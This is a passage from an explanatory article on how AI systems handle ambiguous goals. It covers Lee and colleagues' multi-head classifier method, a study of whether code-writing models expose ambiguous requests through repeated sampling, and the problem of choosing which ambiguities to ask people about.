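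An agent trained in the usual way got the coin only slightly more often than one that moved or jumped to the right at random. Pursuing both goals doubled this lead, and one answer from a person more than quadrupled it. If the random agent had succeeded on 50 per cent of levels and the usual one on 55, for instance, the agent pursuing both goals would have succeeded on 60 per cent, and the one given an answer on over 70. The agent could therefore still fail on many levels after learning the right goal, but one answer was enough for it to identify that goal.

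Lee and colleagues developed a similar method for classifiers. They train one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must give the right labels for the training examples. On the unlabelled pictures, the heads are also trained to give answers that are as nearly independent of each other as possible. For two heads with answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, the training reduces their mutual information,

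Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) · log[ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. This is zero when knowing one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not do, because a head could disagree completely by reversing the other's answers while using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the head that did best.

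For one test, Lee and colleagues removed from Waterbirds all the training images in which the background did not match the bird, so that bird and background predicted the label equally well. Their method still reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 36.0 per cent when the same procedure was used to choose between two ordinary networks. With four labelled pictures, it did better than two other methods did with 128. On the celebrity faces it reached only 55 per cent. A rival method reached 81 per cent there when the researchers used knowledge of the groups to tune it, and 41 per cent when they did not.

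Neither Armstrong's method nor Lee's can find an ambiguity that does not show up in the new cases. If every boat in the unlabelled pictures is on water and every stretch of water has a boat, a head that detects hulls and a head that detects water will always agree. The methods may also find the wrong alternatives. Boats in a boatyard differ in colour, size and lighting as well as in whether they are afloat, and two heads can represent only two of the possible rules. If the heads differ over paint, asking a person about it would take up their time without revealing the water rule.

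### Ten samples with one reading

Some people expect more capable systems to find such ambiguities without special training. They argue that a system that could do scientific research would have to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence, and could then run an experiment or ask someone. One simple check with a language model is to have it answer the same request ten times. If the request is unclear, the model might interpret it in different ways, and the differences would show what to ask about.

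Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this check on three models that write programs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used 378 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs for every task. Depending on the model and the version, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs in 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of tasks. With 25 programs, all of them still behaved identically in 23.8 to 61.6 per cent of tasks.

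Agreement on one reading does harm only when the reading is wrong. The models settled on a single wrong reading in 23 to 55 per cent of the altered tasks, compared with 10 to 16 per cent when the tasks had their original descriptions.

Richter and Papadakis also tested a system that asks a question only when a model's programs differ, with another language model simulating the user. The share of ambiguous tasks that GPT-4.1-mini solved rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still well below the 75.8 per cent it reached with the original descriptions. In 23 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, it returned a wrong program without asking anything.

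More samples would help a little. If ten programs agree, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the model would produce a different program less than 26 per cent of the time. Getting that figure below 1 per cent takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the whole benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, agreement would not rule out another reading of the request, because the model might rarely produce programs based on it.

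The study has no human comparison, and people might settle on the same readings. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's ten programs all returned the largest number of any kind, whereas the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Most programmers would probably have made the same choice, so the programs' agreement may reflect common sense, and the person who wrote the tests may have wanted something unusual. A careful programmer might still have mentioned the assumption. The researchers compared only what the programs did, so we cannot tell from their figures how often a model would have mentioned it.

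### Knowing which differences matter

A boatyard differs from a harbour in too many ways to list. The boats there are drier, often lack sails and may stand closer together. A system cannot usefully ask about every difference, so it has to choose a few. Whether a boat is afloat matters because the office charges for moorings, a fact the photographs do not show. Group DRO relies on the system's designers to choose which differences matter when they define the groups, and concept ablation relies on them to pick the concept. With Lee's method, a person answers the questions, but the unlabelled pictures largely determine which questions come up.

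A language model could help choose which cases the office should clarify. Its training data includes disputes about what counts as a vessel, so it could suggest boats ashore well before boats with green paint. This advantage depends on how the model ranks the cases, which may differ from how the office would rank them. The model also helps little when its suggestions rest on the same assumptions people make. For example, if neither the office nor the model brings up unmanned solar platforms, nobody will ask about them until one arrives.
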